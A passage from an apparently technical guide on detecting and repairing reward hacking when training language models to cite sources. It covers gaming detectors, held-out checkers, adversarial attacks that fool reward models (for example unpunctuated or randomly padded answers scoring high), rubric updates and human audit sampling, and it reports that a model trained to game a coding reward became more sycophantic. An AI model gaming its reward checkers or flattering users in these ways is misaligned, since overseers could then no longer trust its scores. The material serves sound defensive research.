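RHDA's estimates of when a habit started were off by 20 steps on average, and those of Claude Code with Sonnet by 45. RHDA's largest error was on the fixed format, which emerged so gradually that its estimated start ranged from step 301 to 443 depending on the threshold. The simple monitor missed half of the cases, and showing it the scores did not help. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal, so a detector can see the habit only by comparing early answers with late ones.

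These numbers don't show how early RHDA would have detected gaming during training. Wang and colleagues describe the detection as retrospective, although elsewhere they say it ran alongside training, and a detector that can read later answers has an easier task than one that must decide at step 70. All six runs also contained gaming, so the comparison can't measure false alarms. RHDA was less reliable at explaining gaming than at identifying when it began. In one version, it located the start of self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but wrongly attributed it to a formatting template. At about five cents a run, RHDA is still a cheap way to decide which answers a person should read.

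The odds ratio in the table measures how strongly each habit was associated with good answers during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the habit was more common in good answers than in poor ones. On both datasets, habits with a higher ratio appeared sooner, probably because training reinforced them together with the good answers. Three habits per dataset are too few to establish a rule, but copying fits the pattern: copied sentences are usually supported, and in the experiment by Pham and colleagues, copying nearly doubled within the first half of training.

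CHERRL also shows how a held-out judge can share the faults of the training reward. After training on VerInstruct with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 23.7 on IFBench, a strict test of following instructions, while a model trained without any bonus scored 33.3. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares whole answers, the model trained with the bonus scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same habits. A developer who used only Arena-Hard as the held-out test would have mistaken gaming for progress.

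### When the held-out score becomes a target

Every decision a developer makes with a held-out score weakens it as a test. The simplest case is choosing which saved version of a model to keep. *ATTRICITE* compared 22 saved versions on 60 validation questions and used the same questions to choose the settings for generating answers. If every version could solve half of all such questions, each measured score would have a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the errors were also independent, the highest of the 22 scores would be about 12 points too high. The true inflation is smaller because saved versions of one model resemble each other and answer the same questions. Choosing a version this way is still legitimate, but the developer needs other questions to estimate its quality fairly.

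Adding more questions reduces this kind of error but doesn't correct the checker's own faults. Among versions of similar quality, the one with the highest held-out score is more likely to write text that the held-out checker wrongly accepts. Choosing among 20 versions selects for such text much less strongly than thousands of training updates against the checker would. But developers also use the held-out score to compare weights, prompts and whole training runs, and each comparison fits the final model more closely to the checker's biases.

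The developer should therefore keep a final checker that plays no part in these choices. It should come from a third model family and use questions that were not used in training or monitoring. Before running it, the developer fixes the reward, the weights and the saved version, and writes down what result would count as a failure. Pham and colleagues similarly settled the instructions for their whole-answer judges before running them on any answer from a trained model.

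The final checker then scores the chosen model and the untrained model once each. If the result is poor and the developer changes the reward in response, the checker has influenced training and becomes another monitoring checker. The next final test needs new questions and, if possible, a different model to judge the answers.

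## Updating the verifier as the model learns

A held-out checker can show that the policy is exploiting the training checker (also called the verifier), but stopping the run only prevents further damage. To continue training, the developer has to repair the verifier or change the criteria it applies.

A checker can become less reliable during training even if nothing in it changes. Suppose 2% of the policy's claims are vague at the start, and the checker wrongly accepts half of them, or 1% of all claims. If training raises the share of vague claims to 40% and the checker still accepts half, it wrongly accepts 20% of all claims. A developer who tested the checker only on early answers would have found this error in only about 1% of claims.

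*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) splits the checker's score into the answer's true quality and an error. Training raises the sum, so it favours answers with a large positive error as well as good ones. The survey concludes that a sufficiently capable policy will eventually break any fixed checker. But a good checker may last as long as a developer needs it. With Mahmoud and colleagues' strong checker, the share of new credit that was wrong showed no upward trend. On problem-solving tasks, however, *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports that a frozen verifier made more errors as the policy improved. Updating the verifier and policy together reduced the errors and gave better results on all five benchmarks.

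### Repairing a checker in rounds

A developer can update the checker in six steps.

1. Every few hundred training steps, collect answers that the training checker scores highly, especially on questions where the score has risen most.
2. Have a stronger checker or a person compare each credited claim with its cited passage and mark the false credits.
3. Turn each false credit into a counterexample, and pair it with a similar claim that deserves credit.
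4. Fine-tune the checker on these pairs together with its original training data. If the checker is a prompted language model, add some of the pairs or a new rule to its prompt.
5. Retest the checker on old exploits, including some left out of the update, and on honest answers.
6. If it passes, continue training the policy with the new version.

In the lighthouse example, passage E reports that a storm broke the harbour wall in 1953. The claim that a storm tore off the gallery in 1953 becomes a counterexample labelled "unsupported". Its partner is the claim that a storm broke the harbour wall in 1953, labelled "supported". Without the partner, the checker might learn to reject every claim about the storm.

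The retest on honest answers matters most for long answers. If a gate requires every claim to pass, even a small rise in the rate of wrongly rejected claims makes long answers fail far more often.

The policy may also keep using an exploit that the updated verifier no longer rewards. If all eight attempts at a question use the exploit, they all lose the same amount, and that loss cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward. If 1% of attempts avoid the exploit, only about 8% of groups contain such an attempt. It is therefore safer to resume training from a checkpoint saved before the exploit became common.

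### Searching for errors on purpose

Waiting for the policy to find the checker's errors is slow. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a second policy to look for errors in reward models. Those models scored answers to general requests, so the results may not carry over fully to citation checkers.

The adversarial policy tries to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and another reward model scores poorly. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the other model's, its reward is

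$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same request, and $\lambda$ is usually above 1. The constant $C$ is large enough that any answer scoring below $T$ gets a lower reward than any answer scoring above it. With $\lambda = 2$, an answer that scores 1.5 on the target and −2 on the other model gets a reward of 5.5, while a good answer that scores 1.5 on both gets −1.5.

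One test used a larger reward model as the standard of quality. An attack succeeded if the reward model under attack scored the answer above average while the larger model placed it in about the bottom 5%. The adversarial policy succeeded on all test prompts. An ordinary policy succeeded on 1.3% after training for three times as long as was best for its quality. Against three leading reward models, the adversarial policy succeeded more than 80% of the time. Those models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

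Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these answers to the original data, each paired with a better ordinary answer, and retrained the reward model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked. Policies could then train for three times as many steps without showing signs of gaming. The repaired model may still have had exploitable errors that this attack couldn't find.

The method uses disagreement between the two reward models in place of human labels. This works only when the disagreement is large. Its correlation with answer quality was −0.70 for the adversarial answers but −0.05 for ordinary ones. A developer who uses a second citation checker in this way should therefore keep only the answers it clearly rejects. The data will never include errors that both checkers make.

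Other experiments with reward models support the same conclusion. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), policies trained with adversarially trained reward models stayed closer to the original model, and a judge model tended to prefer their answers. Stronger adversarial training made no significant difference to these preferences. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), Beigi, Jin and colleagues trained one model to exploit a frozen reward model and another to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activity. Training a model to game a coding reward also made it more sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user). A detector trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, which suggests that counterexamples can help against tricks they don't contain.

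### Training the checker and the policy together

In a prover-verifier game, one model (the prover) writes solutions, some of them wrong but convincing, and another (the verifier) learns to tell which are correct. Kirchner and colleagues trained a verifier adversarially in 2024, but Bukharin and colleagues point out that the method was limited to tasks such as school mathematics, where a simple rule can check the answer.

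*RLAC* (2025) applies a similar idea to factual text. The policy writes a biography from memory, and a second model, the critic, picks a claim it expects to be false. An outside validator, FactScore, checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed. Both models train on the results, so the critic keeps adjusting to the policy's latest mistakes.

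The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B. The training set had only 120 people and the test set 50.

| Training method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Validator checks every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Trained critic picks claims to check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

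*RLAC* reports that its trained critic gave slightly higher precision than checking every claim, with less than a fifth of the verification calls, and that it worked better than a fixed critic. A critic could similarly reduce the calls needed for a citation reward by picking the claim that its cited passage is least likely to support.

FactScore both supplied the training signal and measured the result, so the table can't show whether the policy learned to exploit FactScore. The critic may also learn to exploit the validator. It earns a point whenever the validator rejects a claim, even wrongly, so it may learn to pick true claims that the validator tends to reject. It earns nothing for picking false claims that the validator accepts, so the policy could keep making those without penalty.

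Joint training therefore depends on a reliable source of labels. *Cooper* (2025) trains a policy and a reward model together on mathematics, and gets its positive examples from a rule-based program. On a labelled dataset, 96% of the answers that the program accepted were correct, although it recognised only 63% of all correct answers. When updating a checker, accurate labels matter more than finding every correct answer, because a missed example does little harm but a wrong label trains the checker to make errors. No equally reliable program exists for checking whether a source supports a claim, but a developer can similarly label a claim "supported" only when several checkers agree, and leave doubtful claims out.

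A single model can also be both policy and verifier. *SPARK* (2025) trains one model in both roles, using tasks with verifiable answers. *Sci-CoE* (2026) has a stage in which one model learns to solve science problems and to verify solutions without reference answers. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes RL-Tango, another system in which training the two roles together improved both. For a citation reward, leaving out independent labels would be risky, because a policy and verifier that make the same mistake about a source would reinforce each other and their agreement would look like progress.

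### Writing new criteria during training

DR Tulu (Shao et al.) keeps the same checker throughout training and updates the rubric it applies. Before training, a language model uses search results to write criteria for each question, and these stay in use for the whole run. At each training step, GPT-4.1 reads the question, eight sampled answers with their search results, and the current criteria. It writes up to five new criteria, or none if the current ones are sufficient.

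Positive criteria describe strengths or newly found facts, and negative criteria describe faults. The training checker (GPT-4.1-mini) gives each criterion a verdict $j_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and the rubric score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, j_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

where negative criteria have negative weights. If an answer meets three of four positive criteria and has one fault, and all the weights are 1 or −1, it scores (3 − 1)/4, or 0.5.

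In an example from Shao and colleagues, some answers copy retrieved text word for word to raise citation precision, and the writer can then add a criterion that penalizes copying. The new criterion applies immediately, including to the answers that prompted it.

To limit the number of criteria, a program calculates the standard deviation of the eight answers' verdicts on each added criterion. It deletes criteria with a standard deviation of 0 and keeps the five with the highest. If four of the eight answers explain why the last keeper left the Harwick lighthouse, that criterion has a standard deviation of 0.50. If one answer copies its passages, the criterion against copying has a standard deviation of 0.33. If all eight give the opening year, a criterion for the year has a standard deviation of 0, so the program deletes it.

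This rule makes sense for GRPO, because a criterion that every answer meets or every answer fails provides no training signal. But the rule also deletes the criterion against copying if all eight answers copy, and the writer's instructions rule out proposing criteria that apply equally to every answer. The method can therefore catch an exploit that appears in some answers but miss one that appears in all of them. The rule also deletes the criterion once copying stops. The run covered its questions about 14.5 times in 4,000 steps, so roughly 276 steps pass before a question returns. If copying has resumed by then, the writer has to detect it again.

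Shao and colleagues report that DR Tulu's average score on four research benchmarks rose from 53.9 after fine-tuning to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. But their individual benchmark scores for the fine-tuned model average 54.5, so the gain is about 11 points.

| Model | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| 1,000 steps, GPT models write and apply the rubrics | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 |
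| 1,000 steps, Qwen3-8B writes and applies the rubrics | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 |
| Final model, GPT models, 4,000 steps | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |

Most of this gain doesn't depend on updating the criteria. In a comparison over 2,500 steps, the model trained with only the initial criteria scored at most 2 points lower than the one trained with updated criteria, averaged across three benchmarks. The final model gained 12.4 points over the fine-tuned one on these benchmarks, so updating accounts for about a sixth of the gain if the gap stayed the same. But the gap was widening and may have grown further in the remaining 1,500 steps.

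The comparison also doesn't show that new criteria reduce gaming, because these criteria include facts that the policy found while searching, which could raise scores even if no answer had exploited the old rubric. The direct evidence on unwanted behaviour comes from a small experiment with one question, which asked for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation. The model answered without searching, and the initial rubric had one criterion. Some answers contained irrelevant Python code. In the run with evolving criteria, the rubric writer added a criterion against this, and such answers became less common than in a run with the fixed rubric. Shao and colleagues report no similar measurement for copying.

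A model that began reinforcement learning without fine-tuning earned a higher training reward than DR Tulu but did much worse on the benchmarks. The DR Tulu paper suggests that this model may still have gamed the training checker, and that differences between the training and test rubrics may also explain the gap.

### Changing which criteria count

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, vary the criteria without writing new ones. At each training step, a program randomly removes a fraction $f$ of a question's criteria from the reward, always keeping at least three:

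$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k\, w_k\, s_k}{\sum_k m_k\, w_k}$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $k$, and $m_k$ is 1 if the program kept that criterion. All attempts at a question are scored on the same kept criteria, since otherwise an answer could score higher just because its rubric was easier. Evaluation uses the full rubric.

Before normalisation, dropout shrinks every answer's average lead over its group by the same factor, so on average it favours no answer. But it makes the reward less predictable for an answer that depends on one criterion. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both lead by 2 on average, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues think this noise slows the learning of narrow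 tricks, though they offer this only as an intuition.

They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, was the stronger judge. Every 20 steps, both judges scored answers to questions outside the training set. A criterion is overclaimed if the training judge accepts it and the stronger judge rejects it. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model, averaged over steps 400 to 600. The last column is the training judge's score on the training questions with the full rubric.

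| Field and fraction removed | Stronger judge's score | Gap between judges | Overclaimed criteria (%) | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 28.2 | 40.3 | 40.4 | 98.0 |
| Medicine, about 30% | 29.2 | 38.7 | 38.9 | 97.8 |
| Medicine, about 50% | 30.1 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 97.6 |
| Science, none | 50.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 94.8 |
| Science, about 30% | 56.8 | 29.9 | 29.8 | 96.3 |
| Science, about 50% | 57.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 95.7 |

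Dropout lowered training reward by at most 0.4 points in these runs, and in science the reward rose. Dropout also reduced overclaiming, but most of it remained, as one would expect from a method that doesn't correct the judge.

The medical gains may not be reliable. With the 4-billion-parameter model, removing half the criteria raised the score given by the stronger judge from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same setting scored 23.1. The 8-billion-parameter model gained only 2 points, in a single run. The science gains are larger and appeared with both fractions of criteria removed.

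Stopping training earlier would have helped more than dropout. Without dropout, the science score peaked at 67.5 near step 200, about 10 points above the later average with dropout. A developer with a held-out judge could have kept the model from that step. Dropout is more useful to a developer who can't run a held-out judge often or needs to train for longer.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because if the program removes one, another still rewards the same trick. Yang and colleagues therefore also grouped criteria with similar wording and removed whole groups. In the comparisons they chose, this raised scores from the stronger judge by 0.8 to 2.8 points over removing criteria separately. The largest gain again came from the 4-billion-parameter medical model, but it shrinks to less than 1 point when averaged over both runs of each method.

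Yang and colleagues also tested POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the attempts differ. It scored 27.0 in medicine, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, and 42.2% of criteria were overclaimed. They suggest that POW3R puts extra pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to game. DR Tulu's rule also favours criteria with high variance, so the result is a reason for caution, but it isn't a direct test of that rule because DR Tulu also writes new criteria and keeps its initial ones.

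None of these experiments shows an effect on citations. In the science test, answers met the citation criteria less than 1% of the time, with or without dropout. Training for a grounded model should probably include the support check at every step and apply dropout only to the other criteria. Yang and colleagues mention exempting essential criteria as a possible extension but haven't tested it. The medical and science rubrics also had about 30 criteria each, whereas *DEEPRUBRIC* averages seven per question, so removing half would leave large parts of the question without any reward.

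### What can go wrong after an update

The person or model that updates the checker can correct only the gaming it recognises. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment with a strong checker, most of the remaining problem was in the rubric, so giving the checker more counterexamples would not have solved it. A rubric writer that sees only the latest answers may also accept a habit they all share. Showing it some of the untrained policy's answers to the same questions could reveal gradual changes, but none of these studies tested this.

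Scores from before and after an update aren't comparable. Suppose the developer uses both versions of a checker to score the same stored answers.

| Answers | Old checker | New checker |
|---|---|---|
| From the untrained policy | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| From the latest policy | 0.90 | 0.74 |

The logged score would fall from 0.90 to 0.74 at the update, although the policy hasn't changed. The policy's score has risen by 0.08 since the start under the new checker, compared with 0.20 under the old one. The developer also needs to reset any minimum or ceiling on the support score, because those values were set for the old checker. The same checker version must score all attempts at a question, since GRPO would otherwise treat a difference between checkers as a difference between answers.

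Shao and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also logging the score on the initial criteria alone. They report a sharp jump in reward around step 2,000, just after they restarted the run, so a log should also record interruptions and changes to the setup.

An update can also make the checker too strict. A rule against copying might penalise the exact wording of a legal definition, which a reader may need. DR Tulu uses new criteria immediately, without first testing them on honest answers. Shao and colleagues did check the criteria for factual errors. About half of the evolving criteria required a specific fact, and a language model with web search found no errors among the facts it could verify. A criterion can still be unfair when its facts are correct, for example by requiring a detail that the question didn't ask for.

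The policy may return to an old exploit once nothing penalises it. Bukharin and colleagues guard against this by keeping the counterexamples from earlier rounds when they retrain. DR Tulu's variance rule instead discards a criterion after the fault disappears. The closest evidence of a relapse is that citation scores declined after Shao and colleagues switched off DR Tulu's citation reward, even though the rubric writer was still reading the answers and adding criteria. A developer should therefore keep known exploits in the retest permanently and continuously track each one with a measure that takes little compute, such as the share of copied text.

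### What to log and what to freeze

The developer should log the checker's version, prompt and acceptance threshold with every reward, along with the criteria in use. For each counterexample, the log should record the answer it came from and who or what labelled it. For each deleted criterion, the log should give the reason, so that a reader can tell whether it was deleted because no answer had the fault any more or because every answer had it. For each version of the checker, the log should include the share of old exploits it accepts and the share of honest claims it rejects.

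Developers should keep a frozen copy of the original training checker, along with a fixed set of questions and stored answers from several stages of training. Rescoring these answers with each updated checker shows how much of a change in reward comes from the checker. Developers should also keep some exploits out of every update, to test whether the checker has learned the general fault or rejects only the examples it has seen.

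The held-out checker must also stay frozen, and it must be separate from the stronger checker used to find citations that were wrongly given credit. If the training checker is retrained on counterexamples from the held-out checker, it will also learn that checker's errors, and the two will agree more often whether or not the answers improve.

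## Auditing samples by hand

Training checkers and held-out checkers are usually both language models, so they can share errors that comparing them won't reveal. A spot audit, in which people inspect a sample of the policy's outputs, gives the developer evidence that doesn't depend on either checker. It can also turn up tricks that nobody has written a check for. But people are slow and make mistakes too, so the sample's size and how the developer draws it matter a great deal.

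### Scoring one answer

The auditor starts with the question, the answer and the sources, but without the reward or any checker's verdict. For each claim, the auditor opens the cited source, looks for the supporting passage and reads the text around it. Suppose the answer says the Harwick tower is 34 metres tall and cites passage B, which gives that height. If the rest of the page describes an early design that nobody built, the source doesn't support the claim, even though the wording matches.

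Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, suggest testing support by asking whether one could truthfully put "according to the citation" in front of the claim. They grade support as full, partial or none. The sheet below adds a grade for contradiction and some questions about the whole answer.

| Item | What the auditor records | The lighthouse answer |
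|---|---|---|
| Source | Does it open, and is it the document named? | Yes, for all five |
| Passage | The supporting words, copied out, or "none found" | E: a storm in 1953 broke the harbour wall |
| Support | Full, partial, none or contradicted, and which words lack support | Gallery claim: partial; "tore off its gallery" |
| Importance | Does the claim answer the question, add background or do neither? | All four belong to the history |
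| Answer | Does the reader get what they asked for? | Partly |
| Omissions | What do the documents contain that the reader needs? | The date the last keeper left |
| Trust | Who published the source, when, and does another source disagree? | The harbour log gives 1872, not 1871 |
| Gaming | One safe claim, needless refusal, padding, copying, surplus citations or vagueness | Surplus citation of C |

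An auditor who copies out the words that the cited source doesn't support can see how serious the gap is, which a grade of "partial" doesn't show. The evaluation of generated reports in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) counts partial support as no support because nobody knows which part of the sentence is missing from the source.

Marking each claim's importance keeps correct minor claims from hiding a wrong answer. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Only 25% of the claims answered the question directly, and all six models they tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on those claims than on supplementary ones. Auditors also need to rate a source's reliability separately from whether it supports the claim,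 as *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for research reports, does.

### How reliable auditors are

Two people who judge the same claims against the same sources often agree. Studies usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *DEER*, two people judged 100 claims with a kappa of 0.80. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators gave sentences from research reports one of six labels, such as "uncited" or "no issues". Their kappa was 0.71 before a third person settled the disagreements.

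*Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026) compares two ways of answering questions from a collection of research papers. Its two annotators agreed on 94 of 100 claims (kappa 0.81), and their work exposed a fault in the automatic scorer, which processed only the first 1,500 characters of each passage. On one of the two systems, the scorer matched the annotators on only 17 of 50 claims. Among those 50, it rejected 14 claims that both annotators accepted, all with passages longer than 1,500 characters. A second checker run through the same code would have made the same mistake.

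Agreement doesn't prove that the auditors are right, and finding the supporting passage seems harder than judging it. When Niwa and colleagues gave two new annotators 50 claims and the passages the first annotators had used, all the factuality labels matched on 94% of the claims. Thakur and colleagues found less agreement when they compared GPT-4o with assessors from NIST, the US standards institute, on answers from 45 systems, using one cited passage per sentence. The two matched on 56% of 6,742 judgments.

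Thakur and colleagues then had another person judge 537 of the disagreements again. Where the original assessor had worked from scratch, the new judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the assessor 31% of the time. The sample contained only disagreements and one person decided them, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o is the better judge overall. Assessors overlooked supporting text in the middle or at the end of passages, even though these were typically only 500–1,000 characters long, and sometimes accepted a claim that they probably knew from memory. A cited paper can be a hundred times longer, so if one auditor finds no support, a second should search the source again before anyone counts the claim as a failure.

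The NIST assessors were generally stricter than GPT-4o, and *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern. In that study, 15 AI researchers judged 80 claims from reports by research agents. The researchers and a language model agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported the claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Some of the disagreement came from unclear writing, since agreement rose to 75% without the reports of one system whose claims often confused the researchers.

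These studies measure agreement, but a developer also needs to know how many bad claims an auditor misses. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DeepFact* by planting claims with known answers among those they gave PhD students to check in their own fields. Of the 143 planted claims, 120 contained a deliberate error and 23 were sound. The students judged 60.8% of them correctly, but would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim. They gave about 87 correct verdicts, so they caught between 64 and 87 of the errors (53–73%), depending on how they judged the sound claims. The students had to check each claim against the wider literature, which is harder than checking it against one cited source, so auditors of citations may do better.

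*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical account of labelling errors, predicts more errors on long or dense texts because these take more effort to read. In a pilot by Huang and colleagues, annotators' attention faded over long sessions, and they verified reports more slowly and less accurately when the subject was even slightly outside their speciality. Short batches and auditors from the right field should help, and planting errors in the samples will show how much.

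Showing auditors a model's verdict saves effort but makes their judgments less independent. Agreement with GPT-4o rose from 56% to 72% when NIST's assessors could see its label, although the two conditions covered different topics. In Huang and colleagues' study, accuracy on the planted claims rose to 90.9% over three rounds in which experts reviewed the verdicts and reasons of increasingly strong agents. Some of that gain may come from rechecking the same claims. In the first round, experts who had been right adopted the agent's wrong verdict in about one case in six.

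An auditor can get most of the benefit by first recording a verdict alone, then reading the checker's reasons and recording any change. The first verdict is the one for measuring the checker. *ragR* (2026), a software package for evaluating grounded answers, describes a suitable blind protocol. Its two annotators did not see each other's ratings or the program's, and were told not to fill gaps with their own knowledge.

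### How many answers to read

If a share $g$ of all answers is gamed and auditors recognise a share $s$ of the gamed ones, a random sample of $n$ answers turns up at least one with probability

$$P = 1 - (1 - gs)^n$$

If 2% of answers are gamed and auditors recognise every gamed answer they read, auditing a random sample of 150 answers has a $1 - 0.98^{150}$, or 95%, chance of finding at least one. If auditors recognise only 70% of gamed answers, the chance falls to 88%.

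Gaming may exist even when a sample shows none. If perfect auditors find no gaming in 300 answers, the 95% upper bound on $g$ solves $(1-g)^{300} = 0.05$, which gives about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the sample size. If the auditors are imperfect, the developer has to divide the bound by $s$, which raises it. The last row of the table uses the low end of the range from Huang and colleagues' planted errors.

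| Gamed answers that auditors recognise | Chance of finding one in 150, if 2% are gamed | Chance in 300 | Upper bound after none in 150 | Upper bound after none in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 95% | 99.8% | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 88% | 98.5% | 2.8% | 1.4% |
| 53% | 80% | 96% | 3.7% | 1.9% |

The formula assumes independent answers. Three hundred answers to 40 questions give the developer less information than answers to 300 different questions, because a policy that games one attempt at a question will often game the others.

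The cost of an audit depends on how thoroughly people check. Min and colleagues, who introduced FActScore in 2023, estimated about $4 per long answer, but that estimate is old and their annotators were checking biographies. Newer work costs more. Niwa and colleagues used three annotators for each claim and paid $2.50 per annotation, which took about three minutes. The answers averaged 11.3 claims each. Hwang and colleagues paid experts about $31 an hour, and the experts needed 90 minutes to mark three reports for relevance, coverage and citations.

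| Type of check | Per answer | 150 answers | 300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, 2023 estimate | $4 | $600 | $1,200 |
| Research reports, 5–8 claims each, 2026 | $15.50 | $2,325 | $4,650 |
| Every claim, one annotator, 2026 | $28 | $4,200 | $8,500 |
| Every claim, three annotators, 2026 | $85 | $12,700 | $25,400 |

The second row is closest to the scoring sheet because it covers the whole answer as well as its citations. Its experts read excerpts that the systems supplied, so an audit that opens every source in full would take longer. The last two rows include searching up to ten web pages per claim, which an auditor who has a citation can often skip. All of these figures may be too low for specialist reports. Huang and colleagues' 944 claims took more than 400 expert-hours over all rounds, or about 25 minutes each.

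### Random and targeted samples

When gaming is rare, a random sample contains mostly ordinary answers. Developers will find examples of gaming faster by reading answers on which two checkers disagree, or answers with the highest reward, which training reinforces. *Debate as Reward* found its empty template by reading high-scoring answers.

A developer must correct for how a targeted sample was drawn before using it to estimate an overall rate. For example, two checkers might disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 answers, and auditors might read 100 of those and 100 of the other 9,000.

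| Group | Answers | Audited | Gamed | Answers that each audited one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers disagree | 1,000 | 100 | 12 | 10 |
| Checkers agree | 9,000 | 100 | 1 | 90 |

The raw rate of gamed answers is 13 in 200, or 6.5%. Weighting each group by its share of all answers gives 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 1%, or 2.1%. A random sample of 200 would have contained about four gamed answers instead of 13, so the targeted sample is much better for learning how the policy games the citation score. It is only slightly better for estimating the rate, with a standard error of 0.95 percentage points compared with 1.01 for a random sample. Most of the uncertainty comes from the group in which the checkers agree, where one more or one fewer gamed answer changes the estimate by 0.9 points.

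A developer who skips that group can't estimate the rate at all and will never see errors that the checkers share. Huang and colleagues' later rounds had this weakness. Experts reviewed only the claims on which an agent disagreed with the current label, which cut the claims needing work from 621 to 361, then to 247 and 182. In the first round, the expert and the agent were both wrong on 11.2% of the planted claims, and the experts corrected none of these, probably because there was no disagreement to resolve.

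### Correcting automatic scores with a small human sample

A checker can score 10,000 claims but may be biased, while people can judge perhaps 200 with less bias. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. People judge a random sample that the checker has also judged, and the average difference between their verdicts corrects the checker's overall score. In the notation of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the estimate is

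$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of the large sample that the checker accepts, and $m$ is the number of claims that people judged. The checker's verdict on claim $j$ is $\hat{Y}_j$ and the person's is $Y_j$, with 1 for "supported" and 0 for "unsupported".

Suppose the checker accepts 90% of 10,000 claims, and a person judges 200 others.

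| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Checker accepts | 166 | 16 |
| Checker rejects | 2 | 16 |

The checker accepts 182 of the 200 claims and the person accepts 168, so the checker's acceptance rate is too high by 14/200, or 7 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 90% − 7%, or 83%, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.1 points. The 200 human verdicts alone would give 84%, with a margin of 5.1 points. A person would have to judge about 310 claims to reach the smaller margin without the checker.

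The gain from combining automatic scores with human labels depends on how often they disagree, and when gaming is rare, combining them can make the estimate less precise. Suppose 2% of answers are gamed, and an automatic detector misses half of them and raises false alarms on 4% of all answers. It then disagrees with the auditor on 5% of answers. Correcting for these disagreements adds so much noise that the combined estimate has about 2.5 times the variance of one based on the human labels alone. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a refinement called PPI++, which adjusts the weight given to the automatic scores. That weight should be small for a detector this poor.

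Most versions of the method also assume that the developer chose how to sample without looking at earlier results, so labels from a targeted audit need reweighting first. The method corrects the checker's score towards the auditors' verdicts, even where those verdicts are wrong. If auditors overlook supporting text in long sources, the corrected score will be too low, however large the automatic sample is.

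### A student project that audited its own reward

A project for the Stanford course CS224R shows what an audit can miss if nobody opens the sources. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer medical questions with references from memory. A program looked up each reference in two scholarly databases. With $N$ references, of which $N_v$ were real and $N_f$ were not, the reward was

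$$R = \frac{N_v - 2N_f}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

where $k$ of the answer's $|S|$ sentences had no citation. An answer with no references earned −1. Nothing in the reward tested whether a reference supported the claim. On 40 test questions with four answers each, the share of references that the program could not verify fell from 85.5% to 76.7%.

Goyal then audited the best version for gaming in six ways. Four were counts of reused references, duplicates, mismatched numbering and sentences with four or more citations, and none showed a problem or any sign of citation padding. The fifth tested whether answers with positive rewards earned them by citing very little. These answers averaged 2.5 references before training and 7.5 after. Goyal treats this as strong evidence, but the percentages imply only three such answers before training and four after. The sixth showed that the share of answers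 with the lowest reward, in which every reference was fabricated, fell from 39% to 28%.

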